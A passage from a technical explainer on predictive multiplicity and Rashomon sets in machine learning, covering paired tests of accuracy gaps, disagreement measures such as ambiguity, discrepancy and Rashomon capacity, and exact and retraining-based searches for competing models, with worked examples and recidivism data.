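The same accuracy gap is stronger evidence of a real difference when two models disagree on fewer cases. If they disagree on 20 of 1,000 cases, a one-point gap means that one model is right on 15 of the 20. Tossing a fair coin 20 times gives a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If they disagree on 200 cases, the same gap means a split of 105 to 95, and 200 tosses give a split at least that uneven about half the time.

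The more two models disagree, the weaker the evidence a given gap in test accuracy provides about which one is better. More disagreement also means that the choice between them affects more people.

When two models rarely disagree, the paired calculation can detect very small differences. Kübler and colleagues studied language models compressed to use fewer computing resources. In a typical case, the original and compressed versions each answer about half the questions correctly, and only one of them is right on about 10% of the questions. Treating the two scores as independent would then overstate the standard error of their difference by a factor of about 2.2. In the paired test, one compressed model's 0.79% drop in accuracy was very unlikely to be due to chance.

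Many published rankings rest on gaps too small for the test to detect reliably. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions. For 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs, the test had less than an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the observed size. After allowing for similarity among questions on the same subject, this was true of 6 pairs. Small test sets also exaggerate the gaps they do detect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives an example in which one model is truly two points better than another. A test on 500 cases detects this only about a quarter of the time, and when it does, the measured gap averages nearly four points.

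### Should a significance test decide which models compete?

Another criterion would admit every model that a paired test can't distinguish from the baseline. In the medical imaging experiment, this would make the set of competing models smaller. For ConvNeXt on the abdominal CT images, overlapping intervals excluded only two copies. McNemar's test left 6 of the other 49 copies as competing models on the test images when the baseline was the best copy, and 33 when it was the tuned copy. The best of 50 scores is probably partly due to luck, which makes the other copies look worse than they are, so 6 is likely too few.

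For the same accuracy gap, a paired test is also more likely to admit a model that disagrees with the baseline more often. Suppose two models are each two points less accurate than the baseline on 1,000 cases. If one disagrees with the baseline on 20% of cases, its gap isn't significant and it qualifies. If the other disagrees on 2%, every disagreement is a new error, so the gap is significant and the model is excluded. Measuring disagreement among the admitted models would therefore overstate it.

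Fixing one tolerance for all models before looking at how they disagree is safer. *Model Selection and Averaging* mentions two grounds for choosing it: how much extra error is acceptable in practice, and which models the data can distinguish. These can lead to different tolerances. A hospital might not care about a difference of 0.2 points even if a huge test set could establish it, and a small test set might fail to detect a five-point difference that the hospital would care about a great deal.

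More data reduces sampling error, but it doesn't always narrow the set of equally good models to one. In *Why are there many equally good models?*, Parikh (2026) distinguishes multiplicity caused by small or noisy samples, which fades as data accumulate, from multiplicity caused by the structure of the problem, such as an unmeasured variable. The four linear classifiers would still tie if each of the 100 points were repeated a million times.

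### Equal accuracy with different errors

Two models can have the same accuracy without being equally useful. The 1,000-case model from the first section misses 50 positives and wrongly flags 50 negatives. Another model with 90% accuracy might miss only 10 positives and wrongly flag 90 negatives, for a recall of 95% and a precision of 68%. With the 10% threshold that surgeons often use for ADNEX, one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations. The first model's errors are then equivalent to 50 × 9 + 50 = 500 unnecessary operations, and the second's to 10 × 9 + 90 = 180. A Rashomon set based on accuracy would include both models, and some of their disagreement would reflect a preference about which errors are worse, which the hospital ought to settle openly.

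If precision and recall are equal too, the confusion matrices are identical, and the models perform equally well however one weighs misses against false alarms. They differ only in which cases they get wrong. This is the strongest case for calling two models equally good, but exact equality is rare and near-equality is hard to establish. Recall in this example depends on only 200 positive cases, so its 95% interval is about plus or minus six percentage points, three times as wide as the interval for accuracy. A tolerance that suits accuracy would therefore be too narrow for recall.

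Two models can make identical yes-or-no predictions but assign different probabilities, which matters if doctors or lenders use those probabilities. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2023) constructs two models that classify every case alike and have nearly the same scores on three other measures, including how well their probabilities match observed frequencies. One model gives a particular case a 9.3% risk and the other gives it 40%, so with a threshold of 10% they would classify that case differently.

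Another common score is AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a hospital or bank usually applies just one. Suppose model A ranks half the positives above every negative and the other half above only half of the negatives. Model B ranks every positive above three quarters of the negatives and below the rest. Both have an AUC of 0.75. If false alarms do serious harm, A is better, because it can catch half the positives without any false alarms, while B can't catch any positives without flagging a quarter of the negatives. If missing a positive is unacceptable, B is better, because it can catch them all with half as many false alarms as A. Equal AUC is a good reason to treat two models as equally good only when nobody knows yet what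 threshold they will use.

### Equal overall but not for a subgroup

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 test patients come from one small hospital. Model A is right for 90 of them and for 810 of the other 900. Model B is right for 80 of them and for 820 of the others. Both models are 90% accurate, but B is ten points worse for the small hospital. That gap would be hard to prove with only 100 patients. If the models disagree on 30 of them, A is right on 20 and B on 10, and 30 flips of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about 10% of the time.

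Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, propose three definitions of the Rashomon set for federated learning, in which many clients, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. A global set requires near-equal scores on average across clients, and they point out that a model can meet this standard but fall short of it at an individual client. A stricter definition requires near-equal scores at a chosen share of the clients. An individual set applies the standard to one client's data, so a hospital can see which models are equally good for its own patients.

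### Equal on the test set but not on new data

A test set usually comes from the same source as the training data, so models that tie on it may still differ on data from other sources. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022; preprint 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) treats underspecification as the practical side of Breiman's Rashomon effect.

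One experiment compared 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, all had an accuracy close to 75.9%, with a spread of about a tenth of a percentage point. The spread was much wider on deliberately corrupted images, such as blurred ones. Pairs of copies disagreed on about 16% of the ImageNet photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet, a collection of harder photographs of everyday objects. In a separate experiment with several copies of a model trained to classify skin conditions, accuracy for patients with particular skin types varied from copy to copy. The Rashomon set that a developer finds is therefore specific to the data used to find it, and models that perform equally well on that data may not perform equally well on another hospital's patients.

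A follow-up by Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, applies this to claims that one medical imaging method beats another. It adds the variation between training runs to the usual sampling error. If accuracy varies by about one point from run to run, a method has to win by more than three points to support a confident claim. A larger test set doesn't remove this requirement, because the variation between runs doesn't depend on the test set's size.

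This estimate is probably too pessimistic for large studies, as Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge. The run-to-run variation came from studies with at most 188 test cases, and some of it may be sampling error that the calculation counts twice. Two runs with the same true accuracy that disagree on 2% of cases will often differ by a percentage point or more in measured accuracy on 91 cases. The extra term also matters less to a hospital choosing between two finished models for patients like those in the test set, because the hospital doesn't need to know what another training run would have produced.

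### Does a loose tolerance manufacture disagreement?

Much of the disagreement in a Rashomon set may come from admitting worse models. A model five points less accurate than the baseline must disagree with it on at least 5% of cases, and the upper limit on disagreement also rises with the tolerance. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) predicts that, as a dataset grows, most models in the set will have close to the maximum error the tolerance allows, because there are usually far more ways to make 110 errors than 100. With a tolerance of five points, a typical model in a large set may be nearly five points less accurate than the baseline, and few people would call the two equally good.

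One reply is to report disagreement at every tolerance. Marx and colleagues designed their method to calculate ambiguity and discrepancy across the whole range, so readers can see how fast they rise and nobody has to defend a single tolerance. If disagreement is already substantial at a tolerance near zero, a loose standard can't be the cause. If it is negligible until the tolerance reaches three or four points, a loose standard is largely to blame. The curve doesn't show which tolerance is appropriate, so any headline figure taken from it should be reported with the tolerance and the reason for choosing it.

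Another approach is to require models to be nearly equal on several scores at once. Ganesh and colleagues set a threshold for each score and require a model to pass all of them, which excludes models that give up too much recall for precision or do too much worse on a subgroup. Adding a requirement can only remove models, so disagreement across the set can't increase. But each score has sampling error. If a model truly equal to the baseline has a 95% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 77% chance of passing all five, so the thresholds need to be wider when there are more scores.

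Setting the tolerance to zero doesn't always remove the disagreement. Classifiers 1 and 4 in the 100-point dataset have the same accuracy, precision and recall, but they give different predictions for half the points.

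## Measures of disagreement across a set of models

The disagreement rate compares two models, but a Rashomon set may contain thousands. To describe the whole set, a tester can look at the competing model that disagrees most or at a typical one, and can measure disagreement across a test set or for one person at a time. These choices can give very different figures for the same models.

In the example below, five models, M1 to M5, classify ten cases. Cases 1 to 4 are positive and the rest are negative. Each model misses one positive and wrongly flags one negative, and its errors are in bold.

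| Case | True class | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | Models in the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | **−** | **−** | + | + | + | 2 |
| 2 | + | + | + | **−** | **−** | + | 2 |
| 3 | + | + | + | + | + | **−** | 1 |
| 4 | + | + | + | + | + | + | 0 |
| 5 | − | **+** | − | **+** | − | − | 2 |
| 6 | − | − | **+** | − | **+** | − | 2 |
| 7 | − | − | − | − | − | **+** | 1 |
| 8, 9, 10 | − | − | − | − | − | − | 0 |

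Every model has three true positives, one false negative, one false positive and five true negatives. All five therefore have 80% accuracy, 75% precision and 75% recall. With M1 as the baseline, all five belong to the Rashomon set even at a tolerance of zero.

### Counting changed predictions

The disagreement rate between models g and h, written d(g, h), is the share of the n test cases on which they predict differently. In the example, four of the ten possible pairs disagree on 20% of cases and the other six on 40%, so the mean pairwise disagreement is 32%. This is the chance that two different models drawn at random from the set would give a randomly chosen person different answers. The mean needs no baseline, but it doesn't show whether the conflicts affect a few people or many.

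Marx and colleagues wanted to know what could happen if a developer replaced the model in use. Their first measure, discrepancy, is the largest disagreement rate between the baseline h<sub>0</sub> and any model h in the Rashomon set S:

discrepancy = max over h in S of d(h<sub>0</sub>, h).

M1 disagrees with M2 and M3 on 20% of cases each and with M4 and M5 on 40% each, so the discrepancy is 40%. This is the largest share of predictions that could change if a single competing model replaced M1. It leaves out people whose prediction would change only under some other replacement.

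Ambiguity includes those people. It is the share of cases whose prediction at least one competing model would change:

ambiguity = (number of cases where h(x) ≠ h<sub>0</sub>(x) for some h in S) / n.

Cases 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 qualify, so ambiguity is 60%. Marx and colleagues argue that the people in these cases should have a say in choosing the model and be able to contest its predictions. Watson-Daniels and colleagues interpret ambiguity as the share of cases an organisation would have to decide some other way if it declined to use the model wherever any competing model disagreed.

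Ambiguity is always at least as large as discrepancy, because it counts every prediction that the most different model changes, plus any that only other competing models change. On the COMPAS rearrest data, Marx and colleagues found a discrepancy of 17% and an ambiguity of 44% at the same one-point tolerance. No single competing model changed the baseline's prediction for more than about one defendant in six, but more than two in five would have received a different prediction from at least one competing model.

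Neither measure distinguishes a case on which one model in a thousand dissents from one on which half do. Cavus and Biecek (2024), in *An Experimental Study on the Rashomon Effect of Balancing Methods*, proposed obscurity for this reason. For each case, take the share of models that contradict the baseline, then average over cases:

obscurity = (1/n) × sum over cases of (share of models in S with h(x) ≠ h<sub>0</sub>(x)).

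The four competing models disagree with M1 on 12 of 40 predictions, or 30%. The published formula divides by the size of the whole Rashomon set, including the baseline M1, which can't disagree with itself, so it gives 12/50, or 24%. The difference is negligible with hundreds of models but matters with five.

If the baseline is left out of the count, obscurity is the average rate at which the baseline disagrees with its competitors, while discrepancy is the highest such rate. Cavus and Biecek used both measures to study the effect of rebalancing training data in which one class is rare, for instance by duplicating the rare cases. Across 20 datasets, rebalancing increased both measures, but the increase was easier to see in obscurity, so a developer who looked only at discrepancy could have missed much of the change.

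### Measures for one person

Someone refused a loan has little use for an average over the test set. For a single case x, suppose m<sub>1</sub> of the m models in the set predict positive and m<sub>0</sub> predict negative. Frohnapfel and colleagues define the conflict ratio as

c(x) = min(m<sub>0</sub>, m<sub>1</sub>) / m.

It runs from 0, when the models are unanimous, to 0.5, when they split evenly. In the example it is 0.4 for cases 1, 2, 5 and 6, 0.2 for cases 3 and 7, and 0 for the other four. It can be calculated without knowing the true class, so a bank could work it out for a new applicant.

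To summarise a dataset, Frohnapfel and colleagues count the cases whose conflict ratio exceeds a chosen threshold δ:

delta-ambiguity = (number of cases with c(x) > δ) / n.

At δ = 0.3 this is 40% in the example. At δ = 0 it is 60%, the same as ordinary ambiguity, because any dissent then counts. At δ = 0.4 it drops to zero because the inequality is strict, even though four cases have a conflict ratio of exactly 0.4. With only a few models, the possible conflict ratios are far apart, so a small change in the threshold can reclassify many cases at once.

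The sixteen models in an earlier section had an ambiguity of 100%, but they show much less disagreement by this measure. Only one model flags any given negative case, so the conflict ratio for a negative case is 1/16. Four models miss any given positive case, so the ratio for a positive case is 1/4. Delta-ambiguity is 20% at a threshold of 0.1 and zero at 0.3.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, define a closely related measure, self-consistency. It is the probability that two models produced by the same training process, each from a different sample of training data, agree about a given case. From m trained models, they estimate it as

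self-consistency = 1 − 2m<sub>0</sub>m<sub>1</sub> / (m(m − 1)).

For each case, m<sub>0</sub>m<sub>1</sub> is the number of pairs of models that disagree, out of m(m − 1)/2 pairs in total. Six of the ten pairs disagree on case 1, so its self-consistency is 0.4. Self-consistency is 0.6 for case 3 and 1 for case 4. The average over all ten cases is 0.68, which is one minus the mean pairwise disagreement of 32%. The two averages always add up to one because they are calculated from the same disagreements, grouped by case for self-consistency and by pair of models for pairwise disagreement.

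With many models, the lowest possible value is about 0.5, when the models split evenly. A value of 0.7 means that about 18% of the models disagree with the majority. Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests on resampled COMPAS data and found that about half of the test cases fell below 0.7. Nearly a quarter were close to 0.5, so the prediction for those defendants depended almost entirely on which sample the model was trained on.

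Self-consistency differs slightly from the conflict ratio in a Rashomon set because Cooper and colleagues consider every model the training process might produce, without requiring it to be nearly as accurate as a baseline. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from models that nobody would have chosen to deploy. The self-consistency formula works just as well on a Rashomon set, where it ranks cases in the same order as the conflict ratio and differs only in scale.

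### When the models predict probabilities

All of these measures use yes-or-no predictions. Many models first estimate a probability, and converting it to a label at a 50% threshold can exaggerate a disagreement, as with the earlier estimates of 49% and 51%. It can also hide one, as in the example from Watson-Daniels and colleagues, where two models gave the same case probabilities of 9.3% and 40%, which both become "no".

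The most direct remedy is to report how far the estimates spread. The viable prediction range of a case is the interval between the lowest and highest probability that any competing model gives it:

V(x) = [min over h in S of h(x), max over h in S of h(x)].

In the case just mentioned, the range extends at least from 9.3% to 40%. A doctor who operates above 10% can see that the decision depends on the choice of model, whereas it wouldn't if the range were 60% to 90%, which is about as wide. But a single unusual model can set either end of the range, and the range doesn't show where most models fall. It may also include values that no competing model produces.

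Watson-Daniels and colleagues also adapt ambiguity and discrepancy to probabilities. A case counts as conflicting if a competing model's estimate differs from the baseline's by at least a chosen threshold, such as 20 percentage points. They write this threshold as δ, but it is unrelated to the share of dissenting models that Frohnapfel and colleagues call δ. The right threshold depends on the use, since a five-point difference may matter in one clinic but not in another.

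Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, instead reduce the spread to one number per case, the Rashomon capacity. Suppose someone picks a competing model at random, draws a label using the probabilities that the model gives for the case, and shows only the label to an observer. If the models all give the same probabilities, the label reveals nothing about which one was picked. If one model is certain of "positive" and another of "negative", it reveals everything. The capacity measures how much the label can reveal, in bits, when the chances of picking each model are set to make this as large as possible:

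C(x) = max over weights w of [min over q of Σ w<sub>h</sub> D(h(x) ‖ q)], and capacity = 2<sup>C(x)</sup>.

Here w<sub>h</sub> is the chance of picking model h, and q is a compromise set of probabilities, chosen to be as close as possible to the models' own. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The value 2<sup>C</sup> ranges from 1, when all the models give identical probabilities, to the number of classes, when each class has some model that gives it probability 1.

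Hsu and Calmon compare three models that put the probability of a class at 45%, 50% and 60% with two models that put it at 85% and 10%. The capacities of the two sets are about 1.01 and 1.37, respectively. The two models disagree much more than the three, so the number of competing models is a poor guide to how much they conflict.

Hsu and Calmon acknowledge that capacity can look small even when predictions vary considerably. For the case with estimates of 9.3% and 40%, it is only about 1.07, although one model's risk estimate is more than four times the other's. With two classes, capacity depends only on the two ends of the viable prediction range, because estimates in between add nothing to the spread. The range therefore already contains all the information in the capacity, in a form that a doctor or loan officer can understand. Capacity is more useful with many classes, where there is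 no single interval to report.

Capacity can also be calculated from the models' predicted labels. If one model gives three classes probabilities of 49%, 51% and 0%, and another gives them 51%, 49% and 0%, capacity is almost exactly 1 when calculated from the probabilities and exactly 2 when calculated from the labels. The label-based figure shows that the models' choices are split between two of the three classes, and the probability-based figure shows that their estimates barely differ. Hsu and Calmon recommend reporting both.

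*Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (2026) points out that Rashomon capacity and other measures calculated one case at a time don't show whether the models also disagree about similar cases. An applicant on whom the models split evenly might be an exception, or one of many similar applicants on whom they also split. The second would be a stronger sign that the data can't determine the right prediction for those applicants.

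### How the measures come apart

Adding models can raise ambiguity but not lower it, because existing conflicts remain. In a large enough model class, ambiguity can reach 100% even with a tiny tolerance. Hsu and Calmon imagine 1,000 cases and a model class that contains, for each case, a model that gets only that case wrong. With a perfect baseline and a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, all of these models qualify and every case is ambiguous. But discrepancy is only 0.1%, because each model differs from the baseline on one case. On any given case, only about one model in a thousand disagrees with the rest.

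*Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) examined sets of nearly equally accurate models that forecast quantities such as electricity demand over time. It counted two forecasts as conflicting if they differed by more than half of the best model's scaled error. On most datasets, almost every point had at least one pair of models in conflict, and the pair that conflicted most often did so on close to half of the points. On the other datasets, too few models qualified to show much disagreement.

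Discrepancy also never falls when models are added, provided that the baseline stays the same, but its value depends on which model is the baseline. If the Rashomon set in the ten-case example contained only M1, M2 and M3, discrepancy would be 20% with M1 as the baseline and 40% with M2 or M3. The three models have identical scores, so their confusion matrices give no reason to choose one baseline over another. Whichever is chosen, any two models in the set can disagree with each other at most twice as often as the discrepancy, by the same triangle inequality that links disagreement to error rates. Ambiguity doesn't depend on the baseline once the set is fixed, because a case is ambiguous whenever the models aren't unanimous, but the baseline helps decide which models get into the set.

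Measures based on the share of dissenting models have a different weakness, which is that they depend on how often each kind of model turns up. Suppose the developer trains ten more models and all of them happen to make M1's predictions on these ten cases. No new answer has appeared, but several measures change a great deal:

| Measure (baseline M1) | Five models | Fifteen models |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy | 40% | 40% |
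| Ambiguity | 60% | 60% |
| Obscurity, leaving out the baseline | 30% | 8.6% |
| Delta-ambiguity at 0.3 | 40% | 0% |
| Mean pairwise disagreement | 32% | 14.5% |

With fifteen models, only three dissent from the majority on case 1, so its conflict ratio falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Frohnapfel and colleagues compared sets of retrained decision trees with complete lists of the competing trees and found that the choice of models also affects such measures in practice. The retrained sets underestimated ambiguity on all three datasets, as they must when some models are missing. They overestimated delta-ambiguity on two datasets and underestimated it on the third. A complete list counts every possible tree equally, whereas retraining tends to produce the trees that a developer would plausibly have ended up with.

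The better weighting depends on the question. If a loan applicant wants to know how likely the bank would have been to reach a different decision after retraining its model, it matters how often ordinary retraining produces each model, and the conflict ratio in a sample of retrained models is a fair estimate. If the applicant wants to know whether any acceptable model would have approved the loan, those frequencies don't matter, and ambiguity or the viable prediction range is the better measure.

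A conflict ratio of zero is also weak evidence of agreement when the sample of models is small. Suppose that 10% of the models a developer might train would classify a case differently from the rest. Five models drawn independently would all agree on that case 59% of the time, and fifty would all agree less than 1% of the time. The agreement of M1 to M5 on cases 4, 8, 9 and 10 therefore doesn't establish that a sixth model would agree. A conflict ratio above zero does prove that a conflict exists, because one qualifying model that disagrees is enough.

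### Agreement is not correctness

If all five models had made their mistakes on cases 1 and 5, each would have had the same confusion matrix as before and every disagreement measure would have been zero, but two people would still have received wrong answers. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, make this point about systems that send a case to a human expert when the models' predictions are inconsistent. Such a system would not send a case to the expert if its models agreed on a wrong answer.

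The measures do contain some information about errors. When there are two classes and the models split, the wrong side is at least as large as the minority. The conflict ratio is therefore the smallest share of models that can be wrong about a case, and its average over a test set can't exceed the models' average error rate. Both averages are 20% in the ten-case example, because the majority is right every time. If the average conflict ratio is lower than the average error rate, the majority must be wrong on some cases. The same reasoning limits delta-ambiguity. For models that are 90% accurate on average, fewer than a quarter of cases can have a conflict ratio above 0.4.

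Cases with low agreement tend to have more errors. Cooper and colleagues tested this on Old Adult, a widely used dataset for predicting income, by setting aside the cases with a self-consistency below 0.75. The error rate on those was close to 40%, compared with 17% for a typical single model on all the cases. The models mostly agreed on the remaining cases, but 8% of those predictions were still wrong.

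A review rule based on disagreement can also miss all the mistakes of the model in use. Suppose a hospital deploys M5 and asks doctors to check every case with a conflict ratio above 0.3. They would review cases 1, 2, 5 and 6, all of which M5 gets right. M5's two errors are on cases 3 and 7, which have conflict ratios of 0.2 and would go unchecked. If the hospital deployed M1 instead, the same rule would flag both of M1's errors. The five models have the same scores, and doctors would review the same four cases with any of them, but whether the review helps depends on which model the hospital chose.

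### Disagreement is not calibrated uncertainty

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about half of the people it gives a 50% risk turn out to be positive. A 50% forecast from such a model means the outcome is very uncertain, but every competing model may give the same person 50%. The models then do not disagree, so the viable prediction range is a single point and the Rashomon capacity is 1.

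Converting these probabilities to labels can make the two look alike. Frohnapfel and colleagues built a synthetic dataset in which half the points lie in a region where the two classes overlap completely. No model can beat chance there, and a forecast of 50% would be exactly right. But they trained decision trees that had to choose a label, and took the true conflict ratio in that region to be 0.5 because nothing in the data favours either label. The labels conflict because of noise that no amount of training data would remove.

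Some definitions of multiplicity combine disagreement between models with the uncertainty of individual models. To compare multiplicity with uncertainty, Ganesh and colleagues define predictive multiplicity as the entropy of the average prediction across the Rashomon set. Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is, and for two classes it reaches its maximum of one bit at 50%. This definition therefore gives the same result whether all the models predict 50% or half predict 0% and half predict 100%. The exponent in Rashomon capacity distinguishes these cases because it equals the entropy of the weighted average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. This difference is zero when every model predicts 50% and one bit when the models are certain of opposite answers.

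Calibrated models can disagree too, as Hsu and Calmon point out, because calibration concerns groups of people, not individuals. Suppose 400 loan applicants fall into four equal groups, according to whether they have a steady job and whether they have savings. The repayment rate is 90% for those with both, 50% for each group with only one, and 10% for those with neither. A model that looks only at jobs estimates a 70% chance of repayment for people with a job and 30% for everyone else. A second model does the same with savings. Both are perfectly calibrated, and with a threshold of 50%, both are right 70% of the time and have the same confusion matrix. But they give opposite predictions for the 200 applicants who have only a job or only savings.

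A third model that used both facts would give those 200 applicants a 50% chance of repaying. Its accuracy would also be 70%, the same as the first two models, though its probabilities would be more informative. The first two models disagreed because each ignored a relevant fact, and using both facts removes the disagreement. It is still uncertain whether these 200 people will repay, and a lender could reduce that uncertainty only by learning something else about them.

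## Finding the competing models by exact search and by retraining

All the measures in the previous section need a set of competing models, but training usually produces only one. A tester can find others through an exact mathematical search of a whole model class, or by training the model many times and keeping every version that scores well enough. Only an exact search can prove that no competing model would give a particular person a different prediction, and it is practical only for simple kinds of model.

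### Searching all linear classifiers

Marx and colleagues search the class of linear classifiers with integer programming, which solves optimisation problems where some unknowns must be whole numbers. Here the whole-number unknowns are a zero or one for each person in the training data, and the other unknowns are the weights the classifier gives to each feature.

They also use an integer program to find the baseline, because common methods such as logistic regression minimise a smooth substitute for the number of errors and can produce a classifier that makes slightly more errors than the best one.

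To compute discrepancy, they look for the competing classifier h that agrees with the baseline h<sub>0</sub> about as few people as possible:

minimise Σ a<sub>i</sub>, subject to R(h) ≤ R(h<sub>0</sub>) + ε,

where a<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the two classifiers agree about person i and 0 if they differ. The program adds up the person's weighted features, and if the total falls on the same side of the threshold as the baseline's answer, a constraint forces a<sub>i</sub> to be 1. Another constraint makes the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, because multiplying every weight by ten would change no prediction.

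The error limit can also be expressed through the a<sub>i</sub>. Reversing a prediction that the baseline got right adds an error, and reversing one that it got wrong removes an error. A competing model must therefore satisfy

(right predictions reversed) − (wrong predictions reversed) ≤ εn.

In the 100-point dataset from an earlier section, classifier 1 wrongly flags 25 points. With classifier 1 as the baseline and a tolerance of zero, a competing model can reverse those 25 predictions and up to 25 correct ones. Classifier 4 reverses all 50, so discrepancy is 50%, the highest value that a baseline error rate of 25% allows.

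Measuring ambiguity requires solving one optimization program for each person. Each program finds the most accurate linear classifier that reverses the baseline's prediction for that person. The prediction is ambiguous if that classifier's error rate is within the tolerance. Otherwise, no competing model in the class would change it. In the 100-point dataset, every point has such a classifier with only 25 errors, so ambiguity is 100% even at zero tolerance.

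These calculations produce the curves that show how disagreement grows with the tolerance. For ambiguity, the tester solves each person's program once to find the smallest tolerance at which that person's prediction becomes ambiguous. Counting the people whose smallest tolerance is at or below each value gives the curve. For discrepancy, the tester solves the program again at each tolerance, from the smallest upwards. The solution for one tolerance still qualifies at the next, so the solver can start from it and save a lot of time.

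The solver divides the possible classifiers into groups and discards any group that it can prove contains nothing better than the best classifier found so far. When no groups remain, that classifier is provably optimal. If time runs out first, the solver returns the best classifier found and a limit on how much better any other could be, so the tester can report a range for ambiguity or discrepancy.

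### Eight recidivism datasets

Marx and colleagues applied these programs to eight datasets from three American studies of people who had been arrested or imprisoned. The outcomes included rearrest for any crime, rearrest for a violent or drug-related crime, and failure to appear in court. Each dataset covered between 5,380 and 114,522 people and had 18 to 22 features. The researchers repeated cases from the rarer class until both classes were equally common, and found that this had a negligible effect on the results. They fitted the models to 80% of each dataset and kept the rest for testing.

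They allowed up to six hours to fit the baseline, six to compute discrepancy and six to compute ambiguity. For the largest dataset, six hours is less than a quarter of a second per person in the training data. People with identical features can share one program, but the solver may still not have finished for everyone.

At a tolerance of one percentage point, between 4% and 53% of people received conflicting predictions, depending on the dataset. This share, called ambiguity, was 44% in the COMPAS rearrest data. In those data, the competing model that differed most from the baseline disagreed with it on 17% of people (the discrepancy), against a limit of about 66%, so even that model shared many of the baseline's errors.

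That model had a training error of 33.6%, against 32.7% for the baseline, and their predictions differed on 16.8% of the training cases. It therefore corrected the baseline's errors on about 8% of cases and made new errors on about 9%. The two models also disagreed on 15.1% of the people in the test set, so the conflict wasn't limited to the data used in the search.

Discrepancy may be a poor forecast of what would happen if a court replaced its model, because no developer would train a model to disagree with another as much as possible. This is less of a problem for ambiguity, which is measured by finding, for each person, the most accurate model that gives that person a different prediction. Marx and colleagues give the example of a defendant whom the baseline predicts will be rearrested. Another linear classifier predicts that the same defendant won't be, although it has the same training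 and test error as the baseline and agrees with it on more than 99% of the training cases.

The choice of model can also affect some groups more than others. In the dataset on violent rearrest, 72.9% of African-Americans had a prediction that at least one competing model would change, compared with 37.2% of Caucasians. Neither group's confusion matrix would reveal this gap, which is in how often the choice of model can change a prediction rather than in error rates.

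On the COMPAS rearrest data, the researchers also tried to choose among the competing models by looking for the smallest gap in accuracy between African-Americans and other defendants. This didn't settle which model to use, because 102 models came within 1% of the best result.

Marx and colleagues also tested how much of this disagreement a developer could detect with standard software. They fitted 1,100 logistic regressions to the COMPAS data, varying only the type and strength of a penalty that discourages large weights. Among the competing models in this pool, ambiguity was 10% and discrepancy 7%, compared with 44% and 17% in the exact search. The pool covered only a small part of the model class, because all the regressions used the same training data and each penalty setting normally gives a single solution. They conclude that such methods can detect multiplicity but shouldn't be used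 to rule it out.

### Listing every good decision tree

A computer can list the entire Rashomon set for small decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by asking yes-or-no questions about their features until it reaches a "leaf", which gives a prediction. With ten yes-or-no features and at most four questions in a row, there are more than 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> possible trees, too many to test one by one.

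*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) produced the first complete list of near-best trees on real data. Its algorithm, TreeFARMS, scores each tree by its error rate plus a small penalty for each leaf, and keeps every tree whose score is within a chosen percentage of the best. It avoids most of the work by scoring trees before they are finished. Suppose the best score is 0.30 and the tolerance is 10%, so a tree must score 0.33 or less to qualify. If the errors in an unfinished tree's completed leaves, plus its leaf penalties, already add up to 0.34, the algorithm drops that tree and every tree that could grow from it, because finishing the tree cannot lower that total. The algorithm can drop more trees by also counting the unavoidable errors that occur when people with identical features have different outcomes.

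The lists can still be enormous. On the COMPAS data, with a light penalty and a tolerance of 15%, Xin and colleagues found about a trillion trees. TreeFARMS can store so many because it groups together the large numbers of partial trees that have exactly the same score. The number of trees overstates the disagreement, though, since two trees that apply the same splits in a different order can make identical predictions.

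Ordinary resampling found very few of these trees. On Monk2, a small benchmark dataset, TreeFARMS listed about 100 million trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a method that samples trees at random from a Bayesian model found 488 different trees, and three other methods, which trained trees on many subsets of the data, found about 20,000. Most of the trees from these alternatives weren't accurate enough to qualify.

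TreeFARMS needs the tolerance in advance and lists the trees in no particular order. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, list them from best to worst, so a user who stops early still has the best trees. Their algorithm keeps a sorted list of solutions for each branch. If the left branch's two lowest scores are 0.10 and 0.40 and the right branch's are 0.10 and 0.32, the best combination scores 0.20. The next best scores 0.10 + 0.32 = 0.42, and the algorithm saves the other candidate, 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50, for later. The algorithm ran up to a hundred times faster than TreeFARMS. A tester could also use the ordering to recalculate ambiguity as the tolerance widens, without starting again.

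### Training the model again

Nobody can list all the good neural networks for a task, so for most models a tester has to retrain. Frohnapfel and colleagues describe the usual procedure. The tester finds the best model by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. The tester then trains many more models, changing something each time, and keeps those whose accuracy is within the tolerance of the best. The set of models kept depends on what the tester changes.

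| What changes | What it imitates |
|---|---|
| Random seed, which sets the random choices made during training | The same developer running the same program again |
| Hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training, such as the depth of a tree | A developer who preferred other reasonable settings |
| Bootstrap sample, drawn from the existing training cases with repeats allowed | A slightly different sample of the same population |
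| Features, by leaving some out or adding small errors to them | Records that are less complete or less precise |
| Fresh training data | The same project with newly collected cases |
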